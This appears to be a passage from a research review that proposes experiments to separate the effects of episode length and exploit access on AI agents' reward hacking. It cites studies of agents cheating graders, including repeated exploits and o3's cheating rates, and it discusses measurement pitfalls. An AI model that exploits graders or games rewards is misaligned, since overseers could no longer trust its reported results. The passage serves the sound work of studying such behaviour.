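Keeping difficulty constant would be the hardest part, because a higher step limit also makes an honest solution more likely. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because their honest success rate is zero at every limit. But they only let researchers study how agents behave when honest work cannot succeed, so the experiment would also need solvable tasks that agents can usually complete within the shortest limit. To study longer tasks rather than higher step limits, researchers would have to choose short and long tasks with similar honest success rates.

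Researchers should measure agents' success rates in an environment without exploits. Roth and colleagues instead calculate how often agents win the games in which they do not cheat. This can mislead if agents cheat mainly in games they expect to lose, because the remaining games will be the easier ones.

Every agent should also receive the same description of how the grader works. METR's two collections of tasks differed in this, which is one reason nobody can tell what caused the large difference in o3's cheating. Agents may also behave differently when they know their limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that no earlier evaluation of agents' costs had randomly varied either the budget or whether the agent was told about it. An experiment on cheating could vary both to distinguish the effect of running out of steps from the effect of expecting to run out.

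Software in the container should record when an agent first finds an exploit, each attempt to use it, and whether the attempt earns reward. Counting only whether an episode contains any cheating would make long episodes look worse even if the agent were no more inclined to cheat. An agent with an independent 10% chance of cheating in each game will cheat at least once in 27% of three-game episodes and 65% of ten-game episodes. Such a count would also miss repeated exploits, which are common enough to matter. Zheng and colleagues found 419 separate exploits in 314 trajectories, and 80 of those trajectories contained more than one.

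The training version would start with identical copies of a model and train each under a different combination of length and access. Researchers would then test every trained model under all the combinations. A model that learned to cheat in long episodes might continue in short ones, and a model that trained without a reachable exploit might ignore one that appears later. *It's Just a Small Weapon* covers part of this design by training with tools and testing with and without them. The full version would be expensive because each combination needs several training runs and long episodes use many more tokens. Researchers would also have to specify whether the models received the same number of updates or the same amount of computation.

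Existing studies contain most of the parts needed to separate the two effects. Thaman varies task-chain length and compares ordinary environments with hardened ones, but reports the effect of hardening as an average over all tasks, not for each chain length. Roth and colleagues vary difficulty, how well the exploit is hidden, and memory across games, each in a separate experiment. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a crossed design with four conditions, two of which give agents a tool for reporting a faulty task. Every episode has the same limit of 500 messages or 20 minutes, so the study can isolate the effect of an honest alternative but not the effect of length.

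The text games may be the easiest place to start. Their software already records exploits, and researchers can adjust both how hard a game is and how hard its answer is to find. Adding a range of step limits would produce a small version of the crossed experiment for models in testing. This smaller experiment would not show whether the results hold in large software projects, where agents have many more routes to the grader and researchers cannot list them all in advance.
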